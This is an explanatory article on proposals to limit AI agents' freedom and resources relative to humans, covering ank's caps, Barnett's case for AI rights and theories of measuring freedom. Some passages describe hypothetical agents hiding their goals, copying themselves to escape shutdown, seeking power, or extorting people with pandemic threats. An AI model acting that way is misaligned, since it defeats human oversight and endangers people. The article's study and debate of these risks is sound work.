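# Freedom-preserving AI: proposals to limit the freedom and resources of AI agents relative to humans

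## Agents, options and resources: the background

Freedom-preserving AI is a loose label for proposals to keep artificial intelligence safe by limiting how much AI agents can do compared with people. Some of these proposals cap what an agent may own, spend or reach. Others put few direct limits on the agent and instead protect what humans can do. Both kinds aim to leave people enough freedom to act, and enough say over AI agents, even if the agents' goals aren't exactly right.

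An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out sequences of actions towards a goal. Researchers have not agreed on a much stricter definition. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed thirty widely used products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, and applied four tests instead of choosing a definition. A system had to work with little human oversight, pursue a high-level objective through several steps (in practice, at least three tool calls on its own), change things in the world instead of only talking to the user, and handle vague instructions and new tasks. They use words such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, without claiming that the software has intentions, which is a sensible way to read such words throughout this subject.

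*Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for agents, describes the usual way to build one. A large language model (a program that takes in text and produces text) gets access to tools. Some tools fetch information, such as the text of an email, and others have effects, such as making a bank transfer. A control program, called the harness, gives the model its task and a history of its actions so far. The model replies with the next tool call or decides that it has finished. If it makes a call, the harness runs it and the loop repeats. Since the model acts only through the harness, the harness is an obvious place to put a limit.

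### What agents of late 2026 have to work with

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* (September 2026) announces assistants that run continuously. According to the Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

Agents have also begun to handle money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reported that the fintech company Mercury now issues payment cards to agents, so they no longer have to use a person's. A month later, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) described a business account from Ant International through which agents can move money under set permissions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which the agent pays without having the user's card details and every purchase must pass a security check. OpenAI expects users eventually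 to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that, under a deal between the two companies, users would set spending caps and restrict which merchants an agent can pay. It also reported that coding agents could eventually use the same credentials to buy more computing power. A cap on an agent's computing power therefore does little if the agent also has a large budget and can pay a merchant that sells more computing power.

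A subagent is an agent that another agent builds, starts or instructs. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, routinely starts subagents. According to Anthropic's documentation, each subagent has its own instructions, tools and permissions, but its requests count towards the same usage limits as the parent's. A "fork" is a subagent that also inherits the parent's whole conversation so far. By default, subagents can start further subagents down to three layers, and no new ones can start while twenty are running. There is no limit on the total over a session. A finished subagent can be resumed even when twenty are already running, and it then counts towards the twenty.

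Larger jobs use many more agents. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes scripts that the agent writes to run tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel on work lasting hours or days. The developer Jarred Sumner used these workflows to port the software project Bun from one programming language to another. The port produced roughly 750,000 lines of new code and took eleven days from the first change to the merge. The runtime enforces a cap on the number of agents per run, and a run that exhausts the user's allowance can pause until the allowance resets. The "size guideline" is only advice to the model, and the warning that appears when a run schedules more than 25 agents does not stop the run.

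A shared allowance limits a whole family of agents together, however many there are, whereas under a limit written for a single agent, the total allowed grows with every copy. A shared allowance still works only if someone knows which agents belong to the family. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, notes that an agent may start child agents that outlive it and pursue their own goals. Foster lists as an open question which constraints a subgoal should inherit.

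### Three rooms, one door, one key

Most formal work on limiting agents uses the same simplified model, and a small example is enough to introduce it.

Three rooms, A, B and C, lie in a row. An open doorway joins A to B, and a locked door separates B from C. A person is in A, and a robot, the agent, is in B, where the only key lies on the floor. At each time step, each of them can move to a neighbouring room, pick up the key or put it down, use the key to lock or unlock the door from either side, or wait. The agent's job is to sort papers in room C.

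A state is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the agent and the person are, where the key is (in one of the three rooms or in either one's hand) and whether the door is locked. That makes 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 90 combinations, six of which cannot arise in play, such as the agent and the person both being in C behind a locked door with the key in A. An action takes the world from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. In the model, the person is usually part of the surroundings. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action for every state.

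The reward is a number attached to each state. Here the agent gets 1 for every tick it spends in room C and 0 for every tick elsewhere. Discounting makes later rewards count for less: with a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one tick away counts for nine tenths of a reward now, a reward two ticks away for 0.81, and so on. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there:

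V = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward after one tick, and so on. The best policy is the one with the highest value.

If the person stays in A, the quickest policy is to pick up the key, unlock the door, walk into C and stay there. The agent is in C from the third tick onwards, so the value is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 0.9³ ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 7.29. A more considerate agent would put the key back on the floor of B before going in. It would arrive one tick later, reducing the value to 6.56.

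So the best policy keeps the key, because putting it down takes a time step and the reward has no term for the person. As a result, only the agent can lock the door, and it can do so at any time, even though nobody asked for this and the agent isn't trying to control the person.

Researchers call this kind of model a Markov decision process. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) instead uses branching trees of choices and chance events, and scores only the final outcomes. Real agents fit either model loosely. Their goals are usually stated in words, without numbers, and Foster points out that they have to learn as they go which observations matter and what a tool will do, so no engineer can list the relevant states in advance. They also tend to settle for a plan that is good enough. A Markov decision process is still useful because it defines words like "option"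 exactly enough to calculate with, but while options can be counted exactly in a model with three rooms, the count is at best an estimate for an agent with a web browser and a bank card.

### Permission, ability and possession

An option is something that an agent or person could bring about if it chose to. Freedom is the range of options open to someone, though people disagree about which options count and how. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes or goals. Resources are general-purpose means of doing so, such as computing power, money, energy and access to other systems. In the example of the rooms, the key is a resource.

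A rule can target what an agent is allowed to do, what it is able to do, or what it owns or uses up. These can vary separately. An agent told to keep out of C while the door is open is able to enter but lacks permission. If it is allowed into C but the door is locked and the person has the key, it has permission without the ability. Having the key is also different from being able to enter, since an agent without it can walk through an open door or ask the person to open a locked one, while an agent with it may be stuck because its battery has only one tick left.

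Foster distinguishes what a software agent is able to do from what it is permitted to do. An agent may be able to email a stranger, make a payment or wipe a database even though nobody has authorised it to do so for its current goal. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the two, defining an agent's "action space" as its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. This is probably harmless in everyday engineering, but in safety work it obscures what happens if the agent disregards its instructions. A rule about permission does not by itself stop such an agent, whereas a technical barrier does for as long as it is strong enough.

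A major advantage of limits on possession is that they can be metered. Foster considers budgets for money, time, computation and risk, meaning the probability of an irreversible error. But operating systems traditionally stop a program only after it has exceeded its limit, and by then an agent may have spent the money or taken an irreversible action. Foster therefore argues for mechanisms that predict consumption and intervene beforehand.

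### Three forms of rule

Whatever the rule is about, it has to set its level somehow, and there are three main ways to do that.

An absolute cap limits an agent to a fixed amount, such as Claude Code's twenty subagents. In the rooms example, a cap might let the agent hold the key for two ticks in all. That is just long enough to unlock the door, so the agent has to leave the key behind in B, which reduces its value by about a tenth. One advantage of such a rule is that anyone who can measure the capped quantity can check it, without measuring human freedom or knowing what the agent is trying to do. The cap also stays the same when the people it protects become poorer or weaker, so an agent gains nothing under the rule by making them so.

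A relative cap limits AI agents by comparison with what humans have. In the rooms example, the agent must never be able to reach more rooms than the person can. People who worry about the balance between humans and machines will want this form because it adjusts as human means change, whereas a fixed number that looks modest today may be enormous or uselessly small in ten years. However, the cap can also be met when both sides lose options. If somebody loses the key while the door is locked and both the person and the agent are outside C, each can reach two rooms, so the rule is satisfied even though neither can enter C.

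A human floor is a rule that human freedom or power must not fall below some level, whatever the AI has. It protects what people presumably care about, their own ability to act, and it lets an agent be as capable and useful as its makers like, provided that nobody else loses by it. What the agent may do depends heavily on the level. If the person must always be able to reach at least two rooms, the agent may lock itself into C with the key for good. If the floor is three rooms, the agent may not even pick up the key, because the person could reach only A and B for one tick before the agent opened the door, so it would have to ask the person to let it in.

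An agent with the right values would arguably not need such limits, because it would already act out of care for people. But intelligence does not guarantee any particular goals (Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis"). Tarsney explains that it may be hard to be confident, before an agent is deployed, that training has given it the intended goals, but is unsure how hard this problem will turn out to be. Enforcing a limit requires less knowledge of the agent, just as a bank can enforce a spending cap without knowing what the customer wants. However, a limit restricts a well-meaning agent just as much as one with the wrong goals, and it gives the latter a reason to look for a way around it.

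A claim known as instrumental convergence holds that such reasons would be common, because agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Tarsney traces its most prominent statements to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Bostrom called an instrumental goal convergent if attaining it would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so that many intelligent agents would probably pursue it. The usual candidates are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, gaining resources and information, improving one's own thinking and keeping one's options open. Tarsney observes that many of these, perhaps all, can be described as seeking power. Between 2016 and 2023 several researchers published theorems,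 each for a particular kind of formal model, meant to show that power is itself a convergent goal. In the three-room example, the convergent goal is getting the key. An agent could use it to sort papers in C, clean C or guard C against intruders, although an agent that only wants to stand in A does not need it.

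## Proposals that AI agents have less freedom than humans

The most explicit proposal to cap AI freedom relative to human freedom comes from "ank", a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites with many readers who work on AI safety. In 2025 ank proposed that no AI agent should have more freedoms than an average human, that all agents together should have fewer freedoms than all humans together, and that the AI total should grow more slowly than the human total. A freedom here is roughly a future that someone can bring about, so having more money, skills or influence means having more freedoms.

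This informal proposal has had little uptake. ank, in *All of ank's Comments + Replies*, reported that the first long post reached 16 upvotes, then fell to 13, and that readers voted down most of the later ones. Another user, Garrett Baker, suspected that the ideas weren't that good. But the proposal is a plain statement of what many people would probably want from a relative cap, and a more polished version would have most of the same difficulties.

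### The limits, and which ones agents already break

ank also gave a list of concrete limits, some of them deliberately over the top. Agents should number at most half the human population, work no longer hours than people do, and be neither smarter than the average person nor faster. They should keep out of uninhabited islands, Antarctica, half of outer space and everything underground. They should run only in short bursts that a human starts. ank later suggested less than an hour, because people can't supervise an agent for days on end. The idea behind the list is that the safest agent would take up no space and no time at all, and each limit brings real agents a little closer to that.

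The agents of 2026 already break several of these limits. OpenAI's dots run continuously, which is longer than any person works, and Claude Code's larger jobs last for hours or days. Agents routinely start subagents without a human starting each one. ank names no test for the limit on intelligence, but the eleven-day port of Bun with Claude Code was well beyond an average person. The limit on numbers would be about 4 billion agents. Reaching it would take 200 million simultaneous Claude Code sessions, each running the default maximum of twenty subagents, so the number of agents may still be well below the limit. Anyone at an Antarctic research station with an internet connection can presumably start an agent there.

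ank proposed that the makers of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, enforce the limits. Chips would not run models on a blacklist, and later chips would run only approved models and output only text or images. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who works on containing untrustworthy AI, pointed out that anyone could get a model past a blacklist by adding a little noise to its weights, the numbers that make up the model. ank replied that a list of approved models built into the hardware would be harder to bypass, though a state might still break it. Another commenter, winstonBosan, objected that the plan depends on chip makers behaving well, and that ank had promised complete safety and then settled for much less.

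The text-only chip would still run an agent if somebody connected a harness to it, because a model's tool calls are themselves text.

### The arithmetic of the rules

ank's general rules are independent, though they are easy to read as one rule in different words. If freedom could be counted in units, which is a large assumption, 8 billion people with 100 units each would have 800 billion in total.

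Ten billion agents with 90 units of freedom each pass the per-agent rule, because each has less than the average person. But they break the sum rule, because together they have 900 billion units, more than the human total. One agent with a billion units passes the sum rule, since it has only about 0.125% of the human total, but it breaks the per-agent rule because it has ten million times as much freedom as the average person.

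If a billion agents instead have 900 units each, they break both of those rules. But they satisfy the growth rule if their total of 900 billion units grows by 1% a year while the human total grows by 2%. The human total would then overtake theirs after about twelve years.

The growth rule is more useful as an early warning. If a billion agents have 50 units each, and their total grows by 10% a year while the human total grows by 2%, they break only the growth rule at first and take about 37 years to break the sum rule as well. "More slowly" has to mean a lower percentage. In the first year the agents gain 5 billion units and humans gain 16 billion, so comparing the gains in units would not reveal the problem for about fifteen years.

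Some of the limits also overlap. If there are at most half as many agents as humans, and no agent has more freedom than the average person, the agents' total freedom can't exceed half the human total, so the sum rule is redundant. It is still a useful backstop, because the limit on numbers depends on being able to tell one agent from two, and the sum doesn't change when an agent splits its freedoms with a copy.

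Comparing each agent with the average human also causes a problem when freedom is unequal. If a tenth of people have 910 units each and everyone else has 10, the average is 100. An agent with 90 units then passes the per-agent rule despite having nine times as much freedom as nine out of ten people. ank acknowledges that freedom is unequal, contrasting Elon Musk with a child who can barely get enough to eat, but the rule as stated doesn't account for this. A cap at the median, the level of the person in the middle, would be 10 units here and would protect most people better.

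### A public tally

All these rules require someone to measure freedoms. In *Give Neo a Chance* (2025), ank proposed measuring the freedoms of humans and of AIs, along with the speed and scale at which AIs operate, and publishing the results. An "Agentic AI Doomsday Clock" would warn people once the AI total had passed 50% of the human total and was growing faster. In the example of the billion agents with 50 units each, that would happen after about 28 years, nine years before they broke the sum rule. For a single language model, ank suggested listing everything the model lets people do and every rule it imposes on them, along with the model's own freedoms and the rules it is under.

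ank has also estimated how the count would come out: AI was perhaps 10–50% of the way to having more freedoms than humanity. ank called this a "wild guess" and added that it would be better to count. The bottom of that range is a long way from the clock's threshold and the top is right on it, so the guess does not settle even whether the alarm should be sounding.

The guess rests on three claims about agents. They can copy themselves almost instantly, while two people need about 18 years to raise a child; they operate all over the world; and they hold nearly everything humanity has written. One reader replied that this confuses capabilities with freedom. That seems right, or at least ank's list mixes the two. Copying oneself is an ability, whereas ank's complaint that people may not modify their own bodies is about permission. Adding up abilities for the AI and permissions for the human doesn't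 compare like with like. ank replied only that a simulation of freedoms was in progress.

ank presented the simulation in reply to a commenter called Morpheus, who wrote under *Realistic Non-AI and AI Coexistence* (2025) that ank was dismissing the problem of feasibility. Morpheus said that researchers have long wanted an AI that welcomes being changed, and that the hard part is building one. ank conceded that the posts could look hand-wavy, admitted having read little of the existing research, and offered a toy model. In it, each row of dots is one moment in a tiny universe. Every living dot can extend a line left, right or both ways into the next row, and where two lines meet, the dot dies. In ank's picture, one family of lines, coloured green to represent an AI agent, starts small and ends up with all the remaining space.

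The published code makes that ending much less alarming. Nine out of ten new dots are "greedy" whatever their parent was like, so the green family is no greedier than its neighbours. The universe also narrows until no room is left after about 280 rows, so some family has to be the last one, however it behaves. The picture illustrates a fear of takeover but isn't evidence that greed or early freedom causes one.

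*Ethophysics* (Usk, 2026), a draft that ank's first post now recommends, is a later and more formal version. It scores each state of the world by the fraction of its possible next states from which the future keeps branching. For example, a state scores 0.75 if the future keeps branching from three of its four possible next states. The AI must keep a forward-looking version of this score high without forcing changes on others or permanently losing any earlier state. The AI's own share of the options must shrink over time, until it no longer acts and only a static record is left.

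But because the score is a fraction, having two good next states out of two scores the same as having a thousand out of a thousand. An AI could therefore keep the score perfect while people had very few options. Usk also lists how to estimate the score in a large world as an open question, and regards conflicts between agents' options as only partly solved.

### A place instead of an agent

ank would really prefer no AI agents at all, at least for now. *Artificial Static Place Intelligence* (2025) argues that even a perfectly aligned agent would make mistakes, because nobody can work out all the long-run consequences of an action before the world plays them out. People have the same problem, but one person's mistakes are slow, and small beside the whole population. A superintelligent agent could make a catastrophic one in an instant.

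The alternative is a static "place", an AI that people explore and that does nothing by itself. The version that could be built soonest turns the contents of a language model into a video game landscape. A player standing next to a monkey sees related things at different distances. The player walks to the nearest, a pair of chewing lips, and the text becomes "monkey chews". A banana is now close by, an apple is further off and an old tyre is on the horizon. The player makes the choices that software would normally make, and is free to pick the tyre.

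The more distant version is a digital copy of Earth, which people enter through a brain–machine interface. Someone hit by a car there would wake up unharmed in an armchair. *Realistic Non-AI and AI Coexistence* would allow AI agents later, starting with slow ones locked inside the simulation. If the simulated futures turned out well, people could have an agent on their own property, provided their country voted for it.

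The commenter Milan W asked how a static place could be useful, imagining a garden where the grass is rigid and the water doesn't flow. In reply, ank compared it to a film, in which every frame is still and the viewer creates the movement by passing through the frames. Milan W took this to mean a simulation in which all events are computed in advance, and ank agreed.

Computing everything in advance is impractical, though, because with twenty things to walk to at each step, there are about ten trillion different ten-step walks. A real version would have to compute the next view when the player arrived, just as a chatbot computes its next word. The place is safer because it has no tools and a person chooses every step. Being static adds little. But these restrictions also make it much slower. A job that hundreds of subagents finish in a day would need a person at every step, and Purplehermann,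 commenting on the GPU plan, had already complained that giving up agents would throw away a lot of economic value.

Having a person involved at every step doesn't remove all the danger either. winstonBosan called ank's text-only chips a restatement of the "oracle" problem, which concerns AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle can't act, but people act on its answers, so a misleading answer can do harm, as can a misleading landscape.

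Another reader asked why an agent that wants to follow instructions wouldn't be good enough, given that companies are likely to build one anyway. ank replied that a single instruction could be disastrous if the agent were powerful enough. For example, an agent told to make one poor child happy, and to do it perfectly, might rebuild the whole world around that child. The worry is fair for a nearly all-powerful agent, but it doesn't answer the reader's practical point that a safety plan has to work even if people keep building agents.

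### Barnett's case for giving AIs freedoms

Matthew Barnett reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (December 2024). Barnett expects that within about a decade some agents will plan far ahead, and that some of these will have goals people don't share. At first they won't be able to take over the world, and their owners will be able to shut them down or retrain them at any moment. An agent in that position has good reason to hide its real goals, or to escape by copying itself to a computer its owners don't control.

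The usual response is AI control, meaning security measures meant to work even if an AI tries to get around them. Barnett thinks that control alone leads to an arms race between human monitoring and AI deception. The alternative, which builds on a paper by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, is to give such agents some of the legal rights of adult humans, such as owning themselves, holding property and making contracts.

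Barnett illustrates this with an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it steals, it risks being deactivated and making no more paperclips. If the law lets it earn money and buy paperclips openly, it will get more of them by trading than by stealing, and it has no need to pretend that it wants something else. The policy would also do little harm if alignment turned out to be easy, because aligned AIs could give their earnings to the people they care about. Barnett wants AIs to have a carefully chosen set of rights, alongside some control measures, rather than whatever they ask for.

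The case also has a moral side, which Barnett developed in January 2025. On a preference-utilitarian view, morality depends on whether beings get what they want, regardless of whether they are made of cells or silicon. Barnett asks readers to imagine parents who genetically engineer a child to exist only as their servant, and who rewrite its preferences if it starts wanting something harmless of its own, such as collecting paperclips. Most people would be horrified, and Barnett sees little difference between this and the way people talk about aligning AI. However, Barnett accepts that people know far less about how AIs will behave than about how children grow up, and that this justifies granting AIs freedoms gradually.

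Barnett also distinguishes peaceful from violent loss of human power. During the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats lost their dominance, but many became richer because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Humanity might likewise lose its dominance and still become richer. Barnett and ank disagree most sharply about this kind of outcome. Suppose the human total doubles from 800 billion units to 1,600 billion while the AI total rises from 50 billion to 16,000 billion. The AIs have then broken both the sum rule and the growth rule, although the average person has twice as much freedom as before. This is a dystopia for ank, but Barnett would probably call it a success as long as nobody used force.

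### The replies to Barnett

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compared the argument to stopping burglars from sneaking around by handing them the money. Whatever the law allows, some AIs will want something it forbids. An AI that can own property gets more paperclips than one that can't, but because AIs don't get sick, it may get still more if it can also secretly start a pandemic.

Barnett answered that differing goals do not alone cause conflict, and cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties go to war when bargaining fails. Barnett thought a good legal system could make cooperation the better choice for the great majority of agents, including selfish ones. Byrnes replied that the bargain might amount to extortion, with an AI taking payment for not releasing a pandemic and then demanding more. He also thought that human societies hold together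 largely because nearly everybody innately wants the good opinion of people they respect, and that if 99% of the population had no such motive, the police and the judges couldn't be trusted either. Barnett attributed most of this behaviour to culture, which he said evolved because cooperation works, and expected rational AIs to adopt similar norms for the same reason.

Another commenter argued that companies and states can be ruthless too, and that institutions restrain them fairly well. Byrnes wasn't reassured, because companies still capture their regulators and sell harmful products. He added that the people who run companies, unlike AIs, need breathable air, and that thousands of identical AIs could coordinate much better than any company's staff.

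Byrnes seems right that legal rights change what an agent can lawfully do without removing its reasons to break the law. A weaker form of Barnett's argument could still hold, because rights could reduce the number of agents for whom breaking the law is worth the risk. The size of that reduction depends on how likely an agent is to get caught, and the paperclip example assumes an agent no more capable than a person. It also depends on how much an agent can earn legally. A commenter on the moral argument doubted that AIs could earn more than their running costs without special legal protection. Barnett saw nothing wrong with subsistence wages, and thought that AIs might earn more for a while, or indefinitely if regulation made new ones expensive to create. But an AI that earns barely enough to cover its running costs has little to lose by breaking the law.

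Shlegeris agreed with most of Byrnes's objections, but had some sympathy for AI rights and leaned towards making it easier for AIs to own property. He did not see control as the opposite of freedom, since banks make it hard for tellers to steal and nobody thinks this enslaves them. He wanted companies to pay their AIs and also to guard against the AIs misusing their access. Barnett replied that a promise of payment means little to an AI with no legal right to keep the money, particularly if admitting to the wrong goals could get it switched off. Shlegeris agreed that enforceable promises would work better, but considered this a difference of degree, because a government that grants rights can also take them away.

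Another commenter suggested the much less demanding step of keeping a copy of every AI and later rewarding those that let people switch them off. Barnett made a similar objection, that a person created by aliens in a laboratory would not feel safe if told that disobedience meant being frozen, with a promise of revival later.

In the objection closest to ank's concerns, the commenter argued that if AIs have rights and anyone can make more of them, they will soon outnumber people and press for further rights, perhaps including the vote. Barnett replied that a growing population usually makes existing people richer in absolute terms even as their share falls, and that society could agree to limit the number of AIs if necessary. Such a limit would be a version of ank's, although Barnett also hoped that property rights and rising prices would discourage people from creating too many AIs. The commenter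 accepted that people might become richer, but said they also want to run their own lives and could end up in a "golden cage". If so, it is doubtful that human freedom could double in a world run mostly by AIs, even if human incomes doubled.

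## What counts as freedom, and whether it can be counted

ank's rules assume a scale of freedom on which an AI agent and a person both have a place. Economists and philosophers have looked for such a scale since at least the early 1980s, though only for people. Many of them wanted to make sense of everyday claims, such as that Canadians are freer than North Koreans. If they can't compare two people, a comparison between a person and a piece of software is unlikely to go better.

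### Comparing menus

Attempts to measure freedom usually start with a menu, the full list of options open to a person, who can take only one of them. Each option is a whole course of action. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, explains why with the example of a mugging. The victim can keep the money or stay alive but can't do both, and listing the two separately would hide the loss of that combination.

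The least controversial way to compare menus is set inclusion. One menu offers more freedom than another if it contains everything on the other and at least one more option. In the three-room example, when the door is locked and the agent has the key, the agent is freer because it can get to A, B and C by itself, while the person can get only to A and B.

However, set inclusion cannot rank two menus when each has an option the other lacks, such as {A, B} and {B, C}. Ten options make 1,023 possible menus, and set inclusion ranks only about 11% of the pairs. With twenty options, it ranks fewer than 1%. An AI agent and a person will nearly always be an unranked pair, because an agent can do things a person can't, such as read a thousand contracts in an afternoon, but can't eat food. As a result, almost no agent would break a relative cap based on set inclusion, however powerful it became. Tarsney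 proved that power does not rank all options either.

### How three mild assumptions lead to counting

Ranking every pair takes further assumptions. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three that look harmless:

- **Indifference between no-choice situations:** all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them leaves anything to choose.
- **Strict monotonicity:** two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
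- **Independence:** if the same new option joins two menus, their ranking stays as it was, and likewise if the same option disappears from both.

They also assumed that the ranking is transitive, so if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. The only ranking that satisfies all these assumptions is by number of options, so a menu with more options offers more freedom, and menus of the same size offer equal freedom.

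The proof starts with indifference, by which {x} ties with {y}. If any other options, S, are added one at a time to both menus, the menus still tie by independence, so S plus x ties with S plus y. Swapping one option for another therefore never changes the amount of freedom. A series of swaps turns any menu into any other of the same size, so all menus of the same size tie.

By strict monotonicity, {x, y} offers more freedom than {x}. Adding the same further options to both menus preserves this ranking, so an extra option always increases freedom. If menu A has more options than menu B, removing options from A until the two are the same size leaves a menu that offers as much freedom as B but less than the original A. A therefore offers more freedom than B.

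Pattanaik and Xu were not pleased with their result, which their abstract calls the "naive principle of simply counting". Cote describes it as a kind of impossibility result, in which assumptions that look fine separately lead to an absurd conclusion when combined. Pattanaik and Xu rejected some of the assumptions in later work.

The economist James Foster (not the Foster who wrote on software agents) relaxed the assumptions one at a time in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010) to see which one leads to counting. If an extra option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, the only possible rankings are counting and a useless ranking on which all menus tie. If independence also applies only to adding options, and not to removing them, a third kind of ranking is possible, which counts options up to some ceiling and ignores the rest. James Foster concluded that the counting result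 comes mostly from indifference between no-choice situations. Once any single option is as good as any other, little is left to compare except the number of options.

If the ceiling were 100 options, a person with 100 options and an agent with a billion would count as equally free, so a relative cap on AI freedom would not restrain the agent. But a ceiling might be quite sensible for setting a minimum level of freedom for humans, which only has to ensure that people have enough.

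### Blue buses and beheadings

Someone who can take a red bus or an identical blue bus has two options, and so does someone who can take the red bus or a train. On a simple count they are equally free, although the train adds something and the blue bus adds next to nothing. Cote repeats a similar example about cars from Pattanaik and Xu, and one about detergent from the philosopher Norman Daniels. Having 21 brands to choose from instead of 7 triples the number of options, but doesn't seem to make anyone much freer.

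Worthless options cause the same problem. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pointed out that someone with a good range of lives to choose from gains no freedom when being beheaded at dawn is added as an option.

In a comparison between countries, this might only cause errors. It is worse for a relative cap, because a company could get more options for its agents by giving people trivial ones. If every person got a million new ringtones, a simple count would allow every agent a million new options of any kind, including dangerous ones.

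Sen responded that freedom depends on how good the options are. He imagined going home from the office under two regimes, one that permits only hopping on one leg and another that permits only normal walking. Each regime allows a single option, so by Pattanaik and Xu's indifference assumption they offer the same freedom, which Sen found absurd. Cote is just as certain that two people with no choice are equally unfree, and would say that being allowed to walk instead of hop makes a person's freedom more valuable but not greater.

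Sen's view, taken to its extreme, would rank a set of options by its best option alone. James Foster gives the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. If only the best option matters, Jill loses no freedom when every other career disappears. By this measure, an AI could work out what each person most wanted, provide it and remove everything else without reducing human freedom. That arrangement is the "golden cage" that worried Barnett's critic.

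A natural response is to combine quality with quantity, and James Foster describes several ways to do so. Suppose somebody prefers x to y and y to z. If sets are ranked by their best option, with the number of options used only to break ties, {x} ranks above {y, z}. If they are ranked by number first, {y, z} ranks above {x}. A more cautious method ranks one set above another only when quality and quantity agree, so it again leaves gaps. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* proves more generally that Sen's combination is fully transitive only where the person's preferences already agree with the freedom ranking. Otherwise set A can tie with B, and B with C, while A ranks above C. Numbers cannot represent such a ranking, so it would not provide a scale for measuring freedom.

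In 1982 Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested using the preferences a reasonable person might have in the same position. A new option would then add freedom only if some reasonable person would pick it over everything else on the menu. Beheading would add no freedom under this rule, but the rule contradicts indifference between no-choice situations. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, while adding hopping to {walk} does not, so {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop} and the same amount as {walk}. It follows that {walk} offers more freedom than {hop}, but indifference between no-choice situations requires them to offer the same amount.

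Other researchers dealt with the blue bus problem by measuring diversity. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed sorting similar options into types and counting the types, so that two buses count once. Accounting for degrees of similarity is harder. A new option presumably adds more diversity the less it resembles the most similar option already available, but Cote reports a proof by Martin van Hees that, with four or more options, no transitive ranking can follow this rule consistently.

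Even a workable diversity measure would depend on someone's judgment of which options are similar. Two versions of a program that differ by one character look identical to most people, but if that character creates a security flaw, the difference could matter enormously to an agent trying to break in.

### Carter's measure without values

Ian Carter, a political philosopher, thinks it is a mistake to weigh options by their value. If only valuable options count, then the reason to provide an option is that it is valuable, and the total amount of freedom gives no further reason to provide it. Carter believes that people care about freedom in general, much as they want money before they know what they will spend it on. Their goals change, and a released prisoner can be overjoyed without any particular plan.

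Carter builds on a formula by Hillel Steiner:

freedom = F ÷ (F + U)

where F is the number of actions that nobody prevents a person from performing, and U is the number that somebody does prevent. Carter counts bodily movements and gives each one a weight according to how much space and time its foreseeable consequences take up. If one person's clap can set off an avalanche, that clap counts for more than other people's. To keep the number of movements finite, Carter divides space and time into a grid of small cells. Where the consequences of two actions overlap, Carter counts the overlap only once, which takes care of most of the difference between a red bus and a blue bus on the same road.

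Cote argues that overlap is a poor guide to similarity. Dinner is much the same at any of 26 pizzerias, even though they are in different buildings. Watching a film, marking essays and playing chess are very different activities, but someone can do them all at a computer while sitting in the same chair and moving little more than a finger.

Cote also points out that Steiner's reasons for his formula support F − U equally well. Steiner wanted freedom to rise with the number of actions a person can perform and fall with the number that others prevent, and both formulas do this. The choice between them could determine whether an agent meets a relative cap. Suppose a person has 100 actions available and none prevented, while an agent has a million available and 250,000 prevented. Steiner's formula gives the person 1 and the agent 0.8, so the agent meets the cap. F − U gives the person 100 and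 the agent 750,000, so the agent exceeds it. A developer could satisfy a cap based on Steiner's formula by blocking many actions that the agent would never have taken.

ank's sum rule and growth rule need more than a ranking, because they involve adding freedoms up and comparing percentages. Suppose ten people have 100 options each and one agent has 2,000. If freedom is simply the number of options, the people have 1,000 units and the agent has 2,000, so it breaks the sum rule. But freedom might equally be the logarithm of that number (to base 2), which puts all menus in exactly the same order. The people then have about 66 units and the agent about 11, and it passes easily. Cote makes a similar objection to Carter: people with higher incomes may be better off, but it doesn't follow that twice the income makes them twice as well off. A cap set at the level of the median person would survive,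 since it depends only on the order.

Carter accepts that nobody will measure all those cells, and suggests using the market value of a person's possessions and skills as a rough substitute. For agents that hold bank accounts, this is probably the most practical idea in the literature, but it would understate the freedom of an agent that has ten dollars and the password to a power station.

### One action or ten thousand

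Carter needed the grid and the bodily movements because the same event fits many descriptions. A driver who puts an arm out of the window has both extended an arm and signalled a turn. Some philosophers would call this two actions, and others would call it one action with two descriptions. If every description counts, everyone has endlessly many options and any count is arbitrary.

This problem is much worse for software. An agent that can pay a supplier any amount up to $100 has 100 options if we count in whole dollars and 10,000 if we count in cents. Counting tools is also unreliable, because an agent with one tool that runs any command can do far more than an agent with three separate tools for reading, copying and deleting files.

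Comparing people and agents at different levels of detail can make either side seem freer. A person who types 200 characters on a keyboard with 50 keys can produce about 10³⁴⁰ different texts, while an agent that chooses which of 4,000 apps to open has only 4,000 options, so the person seems far freer. If we instead count the texts the agent could write and the person's choice among three meetings, the agent seems freer by a similar margin.

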